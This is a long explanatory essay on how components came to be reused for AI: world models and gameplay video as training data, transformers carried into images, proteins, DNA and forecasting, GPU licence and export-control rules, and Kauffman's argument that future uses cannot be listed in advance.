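DeepMind's Genie 3 makes new worlds from a written description. In *Genie 3*, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) reported that the model runs at 24 frames a second and keeps scenes consistent for a few minutes. The SIMA Team let SIMA 2 practise in photorealistic city scenes generated by Genie 3, then tested it in generated natural landscapes, where it improved on most tasks. This suggests that its skills don't depend on one kind of scenery, but Genie 3 made both sets of scenes, and the team didn't test a physical robot.

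DeepMind announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026, partly as a way to train robots and agents. A scene lasts up to two minutes, twice the previous limit, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*. The doubling may refer to memory, since Genie 3 could already run for several minutes but its memory covered only about one, according to Jackson (2025) in *Google DeepMind’s Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training*.

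Errors in a world model are harder to find than errors in an ordinary simulator, because nobody wrote down its physics. DeepMind acknowledges that objects can change during longer sessions and that complex physics remains unsolved (news.at, *Genie 4*). An agent trained in a world model may therefore become good at problems that don't exist outside the simulation (TechRadar, *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible*). The self-driving car firm Waymo has still built a driving simulator from Genie 3 (SMARTmania, *Google zavřel Stadii už před lety, od her ale neodešel*).

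### Whose recordings are they?

NitroGen's videos came from 818 people, who had published them for other players to watch. Magne and colleagues call the videos publicly available but don't mention asking permission or paying. A player could reasonably object that publishing a video doesn't mean agreeing to have an AI system trained on it. Defenders of such training reply that anyone may learn from a public video and that Nvidia released this dataset and network for others to use, though neither point gives the players a choice.

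The SIMA Team licensed its games, paid the people who played them and obtained their informed consent. These steps answer the objection but cost money, which may be one reason SIMA 2 trained on seven commercial games and NitroGen on over a thousand.

Publishers have a separate claim, since a recording also shows their characters and scenery. The publisher of *Grand Theft Auto V* allows non-commercial use of footage on conditions such as not giving away the plot. Richter and colleagues cited this policy, but it wouldn't cover a company that sells driving software. Developers can avoid the problem by working with the publisher. Epic Games, which owns *Rocket League*, helped develop MIRA.

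General Intuition has opened a marketplace where players can earn money from their skills, and its chief executive, Pim de Witte, has promised that its agents will not harm people. These measures address payment and misuse, but they don't help players who object to their old clips being used to train robots.

### Which games are exaptations?

Atari's games pass the three-part test. Companies designed them to entertain people, and learning programs played them unaltered through an emulator. Their lack of any AI purpose was an advantage, because researchers who design their own test can easily tilt it towards their own methods. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) recommends the games partly because they are "free of experimenter's bias, having been developed by an independent party".

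*Grand Theft Auto V* counts as exaptation for the same reasons, at least as Richter and colleagues used it. The on-screen controller also counts, since players added it for their viewers and it turned out to provide ready-made labels. *StarCraft II* is a mixed case because its publisher, Blizzard, added an interface for AI programs in 2017, seven years after the game came out.

CARLA and Isaac Gym do not qualify as exaptations because their developers built them to train AI systems. Genie 3 does not qualify either, since training agents was one of its aims. Unreal Engine was used for games first, but CARLA's developers had to add a great deal before a program could drive in it, so it is debatable whether the engine served the new use before it was redesigned. The Medal clips that players saved before anyone thought of training AI on them qualify, but those the company now collects partly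 for that purpose do not.

As with the magnetron, the answer also depends on how broadly one describes the use. Games have always let beginners try something, fail safely and see a score, which is how human players learn from them. Described this broadly, a game does the same job for a program as for a child, which helps explain why games needed so little redesign.

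## What happens when an AI architecture is moved to a new field?

Graphics processors and video games came to AI from outside, but AI researchers also reuse their own designs. A neural network's architecture specifies which calculations it does and how they connect. The transformer has spread further than any other architecture. Researchers at Google designed it in 2017 to translate text, and versions of it now classify photographs, predict the shapes of proteins and control robots. Some of these uses required almost no redesign, while others changed most of the original design.

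### How a transformer works

A transformer cuts its input into units called tokens. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) used words and pieces of words as tokens. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of identical layers. Each layer first mixes information between tokens, a step called attention, and then processes each token separately.

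For attention, the network computes three lists from each token: a query, a key and a value. It scores each pair of tokens by multiplying one token's query by the other's key, number by number, and adding up the products. The scores decide how much of each value a token receives:

Attention = softmax(QKᵀ ÷ √*d*) V

*Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and *d* is the number of entries in each key. Softmax turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose *d* is 4 and a token's scores with two other tokens are 4 and 0. Dividing the scores by √4 gives 2 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If those two tokens have values of 10 and 20, the first token receives 0.88 × 10 + 0.12 × 20 = 11.2.

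The transformer's attention calculation doesn't depend on words or grammar, so it can process any data that people can cut into units, or tokens. Because the calculation also doesn't use the tokens' order, Vaswani and colleagues had to add a signal for each token's position. The comparisons between tokens are independent of one another and amount to matrix multiplications, so they run well on graphics processors.

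The disadvantage is that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of tokens. A thousand tokens need a million comparisons per layer, and a million tokens need a trillion. Much of the work of moving a transformer to a new field is keeping the number of comparisons down.

The transformer was originally built for translation. It scored 28.4 on a standard English-to-German test, over two points more than any earlier system, after training for three and a half days on eight graphics processors.

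### From sentences to photographs

A 224 × 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, so a transformer that treated each pixel as a token would make about 2.5 billion comparisons per layer. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut pictures into patches and treated each patch as a token. With patches of 16 × 16 pixels, the photograph becomes 196 tokens and needs about 38,000 comparisons per layer. The researchers changed little else in the transformer. They numbered the patches in a single line, like words in a sentence, and the network learned during training which ones were neighbours.

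The best earlier programs were convolutional networks, with built-in assumptions about pictures. Their filters process nearby pixels together and treat an object the same way wherever it appears. The table compares the largest Vision Transformer with two convolutional networks on ImageNet, allowing one guess per picture. Training compute is in core-days, the number of processor cores multiplied by the days they ran.

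| Network | Accuracy | Training cost, in core-days |
|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer | 88.55% | 2,500 |
| BiT-L (convolutional) | 87.54% | 9,900 |
| Noisy Student (convolutional) | 88.5% | 12,300 |

The transformer was barely more accurate than Noisy Student but needed much less computing. Dosovitskiy and colleagues warn that training schedules and other settings also affect how much computing a model needs. In a more controlled comparison, transformers reached the same accuracy with between a quarter and a half of the computing.

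These results depended on Google's private collection of 303 million labelled images. When the networks trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million, transformers did a few percentage points worse than convolutional networks of similar size. A transformer needs a great many examples because it has to learn from them what a convolutional network has built in.

The Vision Transformer's advantage may not have come from its architecture alone. In 2023, Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks on an even larger private collection of images and matched Vision Transformers trained with similar amounts of computing.

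### AlphaFold 2's purpose-built parts

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Every two years, a contest called CASP tests predictions against shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. DeepMind's first AlphaFold did best in 2018 with a convolutional network that predicted the distances between amino acids, according to *Before and after AlphaFold2*.

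For the 2020 contest, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, redesigned the system completely. They kept attention but built several specialised parts around it:

- One table lines up the protein with related proteins, one per row. If two columns tend to change together, those amino acids are probably close together in the folded protein.
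- A second table describes every pair of amino acids. In both tables, attention runs along rows or columns, which takes far fewer comparisons than matching every cell with every other.
- "Triangle updates" help to keep the pairs consistent. If A is 5 ångströms from B and B is 4 from C, then A and C can't be more than 9 apart. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre.)
- A final stage places the amino acids in space, using a form of attention that gives the same answer however the protein is turned.

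AlphaFold 2 predicted protein backbones with a median error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. The 2024 review *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2* calls the system "a radical departure" from earlier ones.

The transformer accounts for only part of AlphaFold's success. One kind of triangle update uses multiplication instead of attention, and Jumper and colleagues originally developed it as a replacement that needed less computation. Networks using either kind of update alone were still highly accurate, though combining them worked better. Laboratories had determined the structures of only about 100,000 different proteins, far fewer examples than Google's 303 million photographs, and building geometry into the network helped make up for the shortage.

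### Decisions and robots

In 2021, Lili Chen, Kevin Lu and colleagues treated decision-making as a sequence problem with the Decision Transformer. They recorded play as a repeating series of tokens for the score still to come, the current situation and the action taken. After training on these recordings, the network receives a high target score and predicts the actions that should lead to it. It beat the leading earlier method for learning from recordings on two of four Atari games and lost on the other two.

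Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) reused trained networks as well as the architecture. Its researchers took transformers already trained on web images and text, wrote each robot movement as a short string of whole numbers, and trained the networks further to produce these strings. RT-2 succeeded in 62% of trials in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for its predecessor, RT-1. Since RT-1 was also a transformer, the gain must have come from other differences, such as the web data and the larger networks.

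### Genomes and Evo 2

Evo 2, a network for DNA that the Arc Institute and its partners released in February 2025, treats each letter of the genetic code as a token. It can process a million letters at once, and using attention in every layer at that length would require an enormous amount of computation.

In *Systems and Algorithms for Convolutional Multi-Hybrid Language Models at Scale*, Ku, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built a DNA model mainly from convolutions, with a few attention layers in between. Some filters cover about seven letters, others about 128, and the longest cover the entire sequence. The researchers compared several layouts by perplexity, which measures how well a network predicts the next letter. Lower is better, and a network that guesses evenly among the four DNA letters scores 4. The attention-only network scored 3.09 and the best mixture scored 2.83. The mixed design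 also trained 1.2 to 2.9 times faster than a transformer.

Its convolutions came from research on language, so DNA research did borrow an architecture from that field, though not mainly the transformer. *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023) reports that an earlier version matched the quality of a GPT-style transformer on text with 20% less computing.

Geneticists already had a good way to spot important DNA without neural networks, by comparing the same stretch across many species. A letter that has barely changed in millions of years probably matters. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) reports that Evo 2 accurately predicts the effects of mutations, including some in the cancer-related gene BRCA1, without task-specific training.

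Other researchers are less impressed with DNA language models in general. Albors, Li and colleagues (2025) describe "mostly modest success" at finding such conserved stretches in mammals. A 2025 preprint from the same group, *Predicting functional constraints across evolutionary timescales with phylogeny-informed genomic language models*, reports that standard models adapted from language processing still do worse than classical evolutionary models, despite their size and cost. The group makes competing networks, so it has a stake in this criticism. It trains them on aligned genomes from many species, an approach similar to AlphaFold 2's, so that they don't have to infer evolutionary patterns from raw sequences.

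### Diffusion and reinforcement learning

Methods of training move between fields too. Diffusion models, which many image generators use, took their mathematics from the physics of particles spreading out, as ink does in water. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues adapted it for neural networks in 2015. Their method adds noise to a picture in many small steps:

noisy pixel = √*a* × original pixel + √(1 − *a*) × noise

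The number *a* falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. When *a* is 0.64, the noisy pixel is 0.8 times the original plus 0.6 times the noise. The network learns to undo the steps, so it can start from pure noise and work back to a new picture.

Early diffusion models produced poor pictures. In 2021, Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol of OpenAI showed that diffusion could beat the leading method, generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes fake pictures and another is trained to detect them. On a measure of how far generated pictures differ from real ones, diffusion scored 4.59 and the best rival scored 6.95. Researchers then applied diffusion to proteins. AlphaFold 3 (2024) uses it to position atoms, replacing the purpose-built final stage of AlphaFold 2.

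Reinforcement learning moved from games to written reasoning. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described training a language model on problems with answers that software could check, such as mathematics and programming. The model writes several answers to each problem, and each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

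If one answer out of four is right and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answer's advantage is 1.73 and each wrong answer's is −0.58, so training makes the right answer's wording more likely. If all four are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from them.

This training alone raised the model's score on a 2024 American school mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71.0%. The finished model, DeepSeek-R1, which also learned from written examples, scored 79.8%. OpenAI's o1, an earlier model trained by reinforcement learning, scored 79.2%.

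DeepSeek also tried the kind of search that had helped computers win at Go, but gave it up because text has far more possible continuations than a board game has moves. It is unclear how much new ability reinforcement learning creates. Yang Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that models without this training solved at least as many problems as their trained versions when allowed enough attempts. This suggests that the training mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do occasionally.

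### A language model with frozen weights

Most of these networks learned new weights for their new field. Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021), in *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, tested whether weights learned from language are useful elsewhere. They froze the parts of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 that do nearly all the calculation. They retrained only the input and output layers, the position signals and some scaling numbers, which together make up about 0.1% of the weights.

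The frozen model did about as well as fully trained transformers on seven tasks, including recalling strings of bits, recognising pictures and classifying proteins. It also generally did better than a frozen model with random weights. Lu and colleagues suggested that training on language had taught the network general ways of computing.

In *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the tasks and found a problem with the comparison. Lu and colleagues had used a single learning rate (how far each adjustment moves the weights) for nearly all their tasks. That rate was close to the point where training a whole transformer breaks down. Rothermel and colleagues tried many rates and used the best one for each version. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

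| Version of GPT-2 | List calculations | Handwritten digits | Small photographs | Photographs read pixel by pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, random weights | 38.9 | 98.0 | 61.8 | 44.2 |
| Frozen, trained on language | 46.1 | 98.5 | 66.3 | 54.7 |
| Fully trained from scratch | 57.6 | 98.7 | 77.8 | 62.0 |

With properly chosen learning rates, training the whole model from scratch beat the frozen language model on all four tasks. The original software had also cut long list problems short and left out closing brackets, which made those problems impossible to solve.

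Language training helped the frozen model on every task. When Rothermel and colleagues retrained all of the language model's weights, it beat a model trained from scratch by about five percentage points on the pixel-by-pixel photographs, but showed no clear advantage on list calculations or ordinary small photographs. Language training is therefore sometimes a useful starting point, but the evidence that it produces a universal computing engine is weak.

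### Failures on time series and tables

Transformers can do worse than much simpler models at forecasting electricity use or traffic, even though the data already form a sequence and so seem to suit a transformer. In *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (2022), Ailing Zeng and colleagues compared five transformers designed for long forecasts with models that calculate each future value as a weighted sum of past ones. Such a model needs only 336 × 96 = 32,256 weights to forecast 96 hours from the previous 336. The simple models were more accurate on all nine datasets, often with errors 20% to 50% smaller.

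Zeng and colleagues also shuffled the past values before giving them to the networks. This hardly worsened the transformers' forecasts of exchange rates, so the transformers could not have been relying much on the order. A single hourly reading also carries far less meaning than a word.

Later that year, Yuqi Nie and colleagues applied the idea that had worked for photographs. They grouped neighbouring readings into patches and used each patch as a token, and their transformer beat the simple models on most tests. Amazon's Chronos-2 (2025) is a transformer trained on many different series, so it can forecast a new one without further training. Amazon reports that it leads several public comparisons. Reusing a language model's weights has been less successful. When Mingtian Tan and colleagues (2024) removed the language model from three forecasting systems, the forecasts were as good or better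 in most cases.

Neural networks took longer to succeed on tables of data. The leading methods for tables combine the predictions of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions such as "Is the customer over 40?" Léo Grinsztajn and colleagues (2022) compared these methods with neural networks, including transformers, on 45 datasets with around 10,000 rows. The tree-based methods were more accurate, even after extensive tuning of both. Irrelevant columns reduced the neural networks' accuracy more, and the networks had trouble fitting sudden jumps, such as a price that changes at a legal age limit. When the researchers mixed the columns together mathematically, which destroys their separate meanings, the tree-based methods lost their lead.

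TabPFN, a transformer made for tables, has changed this result for smaller datasets. Its designers trained it on millions of artificial tables, so it can fill in the missing answers in a new table without adjusting its weights. In *Nature* in January 2025, they reported that on tables of up to 10,000 rows, it took 2.8 seconds to outperform a combination of the best earlier methods tuned for four hours. A version from November 2025 handles 50,000 rows. Both results come from the developers. Trees remain a sensible choice for much larger tables or computers without a graphics processor.

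### Which moves were exaptations?

| Move | New use not a design aim? | Useful before redesign? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, from text to images | Yes, though its designers foresaw it | Yes, with enough data | Exaptation |
| Attention, from text to AlphaFold 2 | Yes | No | Adaptation of a reused part |
| Hyena convolutions, from text to DNA | Uncertain | Yes | Possible exaptation |
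| Diffusion mathematics, from physics to images | Yes | No | Adaptation of reused knowledge |
| Reinforcement learning, from games to text | Doubtful | Yes | Closer to a planned general use |

Every part in the table had an earlier use. The transformer's move to images resembles the phonograph's move to music. Vaswani and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they planned to try the network on images, audio and video, but they had designed and tuned it for text. Hyena may not be a case of exaptation, because some of its designers applied it to DNA within four months and may have had that use in mind from the start.

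Researchers first adjusted language models by reinforcement learning with an algorithm called PPO, which its designers had tested on Atari games and simulated robots. But the designers meant it for any problem with rewards, so text fell within its intended use and was not an exaptation. One can also object to calling the transformer's move to new fields an exaptation, though less strongly, since its function has not changed if one describes it as finding relations among units of data.

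### Were experts surprised?

The transfer to images was foreseeable well in advance. The 2017 plan was public, and *Image Transformer* (2018) reported that attention could generate images better than the previous best methods of its type. But in 2020 Dosovitskiy and colleagues still described convolutional networks as dominant in image recognition, and they found that their simple approach worked "surprisingly well" after training on large datasets. The surprise concerned scale more than transfer, because a transformer with almost no built-in assumptions about images could outperform convolutional networks if it was trained on enough images.

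AlphaFold 2 is different because the number of known structures had not suddenly grown. Other researchers could already see from its predecessor's clear lead in 2018 that neural networks were improving quickly at this problem. The new design accounted for much of the next improvement, which reduced the typical error from about the width of two carbon atoms to less than the width of one.

According to *Evo 2*, the Arc Institute's account of the first year of the network it developed, Evo 2 can learn from examples in its prompt, an ability people had assumed depended on human language.

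In forecasting, transformers unexpectedly did worse than Zeng and colleagues' simple models. One of those transformers, Informer, had won an outstanding paper award at a major AI conference in 2021. Researchers had been comparing each new transformer mainly with other complicated networks, and a comparison with a weighted sum of past values would have exposed the problem sooner.

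## Can makers and governments prevent unplanned uses of a chip?

Nvidia has twice tried to stop customers from using its gaming cards in ways it didn't want. Governments have also restricted game consoles and graphics processors, usually because they feared a military use. Such a restriction can target either a use, such as mining Ethereum, or a measurable property, such as arithmetic speed. Both are awkward for a chip that does the same kind of arithmetic whether it is rendering a game or training a neural network. A ban on one use permits all the others, including those nobody has thought of yet, and enforcing it requires finding out what each owner is doing. A limit on speed applies to every fast chip, whatever the buyer wants it for.

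### Nvidia's licence for gaming cards

Nvidia first relied on a technical limit, slowing down 64-bit arithmetic on its gaming cards. This made no difference to games but gave scientists a reason to buy its more expensive Tesla cards. According to bit-tech's *Nvidia clamps down on GeForce use in data centres*, the limit mattered less once customers turned to newer kinds of work and began filling data centres with gaming cards. The Register's *Nvidia* (2018) lists a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti at $699 and a Tesla V100 at over $9,000. The V100 was about 20 times as fast at 64-bit arithmetic, but people training neural networks didn't need that.

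Around the end of 2017, Nvidia banned the use itself. It added a clause to the licence for its GeForce and Titan drivers, the software that operates the cards, forbidding their use in data centres except for blockchain processing, which includes cryptocurrency mining. (Lambda's *NVIDIA GeForce Datacenter Ban* dates the change to 30 November, but The Register found a copy from 31 December without the clause.)

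Nvidia said it had not designed GeForce cards to run around the clock in crowded racks. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia updates GeForce EULA to prohibit data center use* reports that many people thought the company wanted to protect sales of its expensive Tesla cards. Both explanations may be true, but the exception for blockchain fits the sales explanation better, because miners also run cards around the clock in racks but were unlikely to pay for a Tesla.

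The clause banning datacenter use didn't define "datacenter". Nvidia told The Register that it didn't intend to stop researchers who worked on a smaller scale, and that it would discuss other cases with each customer. By its terms, the licence with the exception for blockchain work covers only the software, not the sale of the card. The ban still has some force because the cards can't reach their full speed without Nvidia's driver. It remained in Nvidia's February 2025 driver licence, which no longer exempts blockchain work.

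### The limiter on Ethereum mining

By 2021, miners were competing with gamers for cards, and Nvidia was trying to discourage mining, a use it had exempted in 2017. In *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, Wuebbling (2021) announced that the driver for the new GeForce RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum's mining calculation and cut mining speed by about half. Nvidia would also sell separate mining cards without display outputs. In May, according to Wuebbling's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, Nvidia extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards.

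A limiter of this kind has to distinguish the unwanted calculation from all others. Nvidia's limiter acted only on Ethereum's mining algorithm and close relatives of it, as ITPro's *Nvidia's RTX 3060 GPU will self-throttle if used for crypto mining* notes. Mining other cryptocurrencies therefore ran at full speed, as did neural networks, which Nvidia did not want to slow down.

Nvidia's limit on Ethereum mining held for about a year, with an interruption. In March 2021, Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed the limit in some configurations, and later reinstated it (Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*). Mining programs then recovered up to 70% of the cards' normal speed, and one reached 100% about a year after the May extension of the limit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*. Ethereum ended mining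 in September 2022, and a month later users found that Nvidia had quietly dropped the limiter (TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022)).

The separate mining cards weren't clearly a good buy either. In AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*, the most efficient of them makes 0.27 million guesses a second per watt, compared with 0.44 million for an unrestricted RTX 3080. The comparison is rough because the figures for the two kinds of card came from different sources.

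### PlayStations as military equipment

Sony launched the PlayStation 2 in Japan on 4 March 2000 and shipped 1.4 million in the first month. Japan's trade ministry restricted exports of the console almost immediately. Hong, writing for a games trade site, says the ministry first objected to the console's encryption and then, in April, to the possible use of its parts in weapons. Widescreen Review's *Japan Slaps Export Controls On PlayStation2* (2000) gives missile guidance as an example. Exporting possible military technology worth more than $472 required a licence, so anyone sending two consoles abroad would have had to apply for one.

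The strict controls lasted only weeks. On 18 April the trade minister, Takashi Fukaya, simplified the export procedure because the console was "after all, a general-purpose product" (quoted in DVD Review, *Do they know what they want?*). Sony already had permission to export to the United States and Europe and had described the controls as extra paperwork (Widescreen Review). The ministry may also have overrated the console, which had a high peak speed but lacked the memory, reliability and scientific software of a real supercomputer (Make Tech Easier).

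Ten years later, the US Air Force Research Laboratory did build a supercomputer from game consoles. Its Condor Cluster linked 1,760 PlayStation 3s and 168 graphics processors (Littell, *AFRL to hold ribbon cutting for Condor supercomputer* (2010)), though another Air Force article gives 1,716 consoles. It cost about $2 million, which the laboratory put at 5% to 10% of the price of an equivalent machine built from scratch (Popular Science, *Air Force Unveils Fastest Defense Supercomputer, Made of 1,760 PlayStation 3s* (2010)). Planned uses included sharpening radar images, processing satellite pictures and conducting AI research (*US Air Force connects 1,760 PlayStation 3's to build supercomputer* (2010)).

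The cluster is a plausible exaptation, but the use was close to Sony's aims. Chrisman (2020) quotes Ken Kutaragi, the head of Sony's games business, as saying that the company meant to give the PlayStation 3 "supercomputer calculation capabilities for home entertainment".

Together, the two cases suggest that the Japanese ministry's general worry was reasonable but its remedy was weak. No ministry can track every console after it is sold, and a cluster of Condor's size needs only about one in 800 of the consoles Sony shipped in the PlayStation 2's first month.

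### A performance limit for AI chips

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, restricted sales of advanced chips to China. It wanted to slow China's development of weapons and surveillance systems, partly by limiting the country's AI. But BIS (2022) acknowledged that the data processing these chips make possible "has multiple uses", and its rule identified the chips by performance.

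A chip needed a licence if it met two conditions. Its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits per operation had to be at least 4,800, and it had to be able to exchange at least 600 billion bytes a second with other chips. Training a large model takes many chips that constantly share results, so the second condition spared chips that people mostly use alone. It also left Nvidia an easy way to keep selling to China, with the A800, a version of its A100 data-centre chip that did arithmetic just as fast but exchanged only 400 billion bytes a second.

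A year later BIS tightened the rule because chips below the 2022 limits "were still useful for training advanced AI", as Export Compliance Daily quotes it. BIS removed the condition about exchanging data (National Law Review (2023)) and restated the speed limit as "total processing performance" (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

The speed is the chip's theoretical peak, counting a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. The RTX 4090, then Nvidia's fastest gaming card, can do 660.6 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 660.6 × 8 = 5,285. It is half as fast with 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP.

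The RTX 4090 was over the limit of 4,800. It had also been over the similar limit in 2022, but it could exchange only about 64 billion bytes a second with the rest of the computer, too little to meet the other condition for control. The card therefore became a controlled chip without any change to its design, and BIS didn't have to show that anyone in China was training models on it.

Data-centre chips face stricter limits. They also come under the rule's upper tier if their TPP is at least 1,600 and their "performance density", the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. This covers small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine. A lower tier covers some less dense chips. Chips that the maker neither designed nor marketed for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800. Baker McKenzie notes that this exclusion covers certain high-end gaming chips.

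| Chip | Marketed for | TPP | Controlled under the 2023 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Data centres | About 15,800 | Yes |
| RTX 4090 | Games | 5,285 | Yes |
| RTX 4090 D | Games | About 4,700 | No |

Nvidia made the RTX 4090 D for China by switching off about 11% of the arithmetic units. Its performance density is about 7.7, so the same chip would need a licence if Nvidia marketed it for data centres. The exemption depends on the maker's intentions, as does the second condition of the three-part test for exaptation. Without an upper limit, the exemption would cover every gaming card that people had repurposed for AI.

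BIS also created the Notified Advanced Computing licence exception, which Mondaq describes as meant for consumer chips with AI capabilities. It lets a company notify BIS of a planned sale and go ahead if BIS doesn't object. Gaming cards above the 4,800 limit could qualify, so the limit did not ban their sale outright.

Companies complained that the export controls were too broad and complex. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), responds to 43 public comments on the first rule. One commenter warned that smaller firms would refuse legitimate sales because they couldn't tell what the rule covered. A member of Congress passed on a company's fear that foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones, would take over the business. BIS denied that only a few experts could understand the rule, but it simplified the rule's calculation.

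### Controls on renting chips

A company that can't buy a chip may be able to rent time on one abroad. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that export rules did not cover the sale of computing capacity, because the provider sends no hardware, software or technology to the customer (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). In November 2026 it changed this position with a rule on remote access, which it announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

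The new rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply controlled chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The same applies to companies from other countries under a US arms embargo. Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 750 H100s (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)), or about 2,270 RTX 4090s. Linked data centres count as one. The rule exempts computing power used only to recommend products or content to shoppers and social media users, but not if the system also generates text or pictures.

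Compliance is difficult to check. A supplier has to ask who owns or controls the data centre's customers, and if the centre won't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use (Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026)). A customer with no Chinese owner may still be training a model for a Chinese company. If the use changes after delivery, the owner of the installed chips may need a licence (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). Nvidia has begun to require partners to do 51% of their business with non-Chinese clients and to join its tracking system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*.

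The November rule left the technical limits for chips unchanged, as Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes. The RTX 4090 D is therefore still not a controlled chip, and a data centre full of these cards appears to fall outside the new control. Nvidia's driver licence forbids such a data centre, but the licence is a private agreement between Nvidia and its customer.

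### Should a rule name a property or a use?

A customs officer can look up a chip's total processing performance (TPP) before export, but can't see what the buyer will do with the chip. A limit on TPP also covers uses nobody has named, provided they need fast arithmetic of the kind TPP measures. Nvidia's earlier limit on 64-bit speed didn't prevent the use of gaming chips for deep learning, because deep learning doesn't need 64-bit arithmetic.

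A fixed export limit also affects Chinese gamers who want an RTX 4090 for games. It covers more gaming cards each generation because the cards keep getting faster. Raising the limit would spare gamers but would also allow exports of chips that are useful for AI.

Rules about use avoid this problem, and they make sense when there are few customers to watch. BIS can plausibly question the operators of large data centres, whereas the Japanese ministry couldn't have questioned the buyers of a million consoles. Combining the two approaches, as BIS now does, seems better than relying on either alone, though it makes the rules complicated for companies to follow.

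### Have the export controls worked?

The controls changed where chips went. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that demand fell sharply in China and rose in neighbouring countries, where data centres rented computing power to Chinese companies. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips. Renting appeared legal at the time, although BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule had already restricted it.

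Some chips may also have reached China illegally. Since 2024, US officials have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China (ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026)).

Chips designed to fit under the limits were useful too. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had made to comply with the 2022 rule, to train the model on which it built R1. This is strong evidence that the first limits were too loose to keep China from training advanced models, but weaker evidence that the controls as a whole failed, because DeepSeek might have trained a larger model, or trained it sooner, without them.

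## Can the future uses of a component be listed in advance?

A rule that bans particular uses of a chip doesn't cover any use its writers failed to think of. The American theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman argues that nobody, however well informed, could think of every use. He made this argument about living things, technology and the economy in his book *Investigations* (2000), and he and several co-authors have since developed it and applied it to AI. They call a thing's possible uses "unprestatable", meaning that nobody can state them all in advance.

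Kauffman came to this through a problem with applying the method of physics to biology. A physicist studying billiard balls starts with a fixed set of variables, such as positions and speeds, and works out how they change. In Edge's *The Adjacent Possible*, Kauffman says he can't see how to begin that way in biology, because nobody knows ahead of time "what the variables will be".

Kauffman's usual biological example is the swim bladder, which lets a fish hover in the water. In *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012) write that water got into the lungs of some early fish, and a sac holding both air and water turned out to help with buoyancy. Once the bladder existed, a worm or a bacterium could evolve to live inside it. They ask whether anyone could name every such change of use that might occur in the human body over the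 next three million years, and they expect that no one could.

### The screwdriver

For artefacts, Kauffman uses a screwdriver. The fullest version is in Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The World Is Not a Theorem*, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. A screwdriver can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. Tied to a stick, it can spear a fish, and its owner can rent out the spear for 5% of the catch.
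2. The number of its uses, alone or with other things, is indefinite. It isn't 17 or 213, and it grows as the world changes. Nobody could have short-circuited an electrical connection with a screwdriver in 1265.
3. The uses have no natural order. Whole numbers do, since each one has a next.
4. One use doesn't imply another. Somebody who uses an engine block as a paperweight can't deduce from this that its corners will crack coconuts.
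5. Therefore no procedure can list all the uses.

People draw three different conclusions from this argument, often without separating them.

| Claim | What it says about the screwdriver |
|---|---|
| Incompleteness | No list contains all its future uses |
| No probabilities | Nobody can sensibly say how likely its future uses are |
| No foresight | Nobody can pick out the important future uses |

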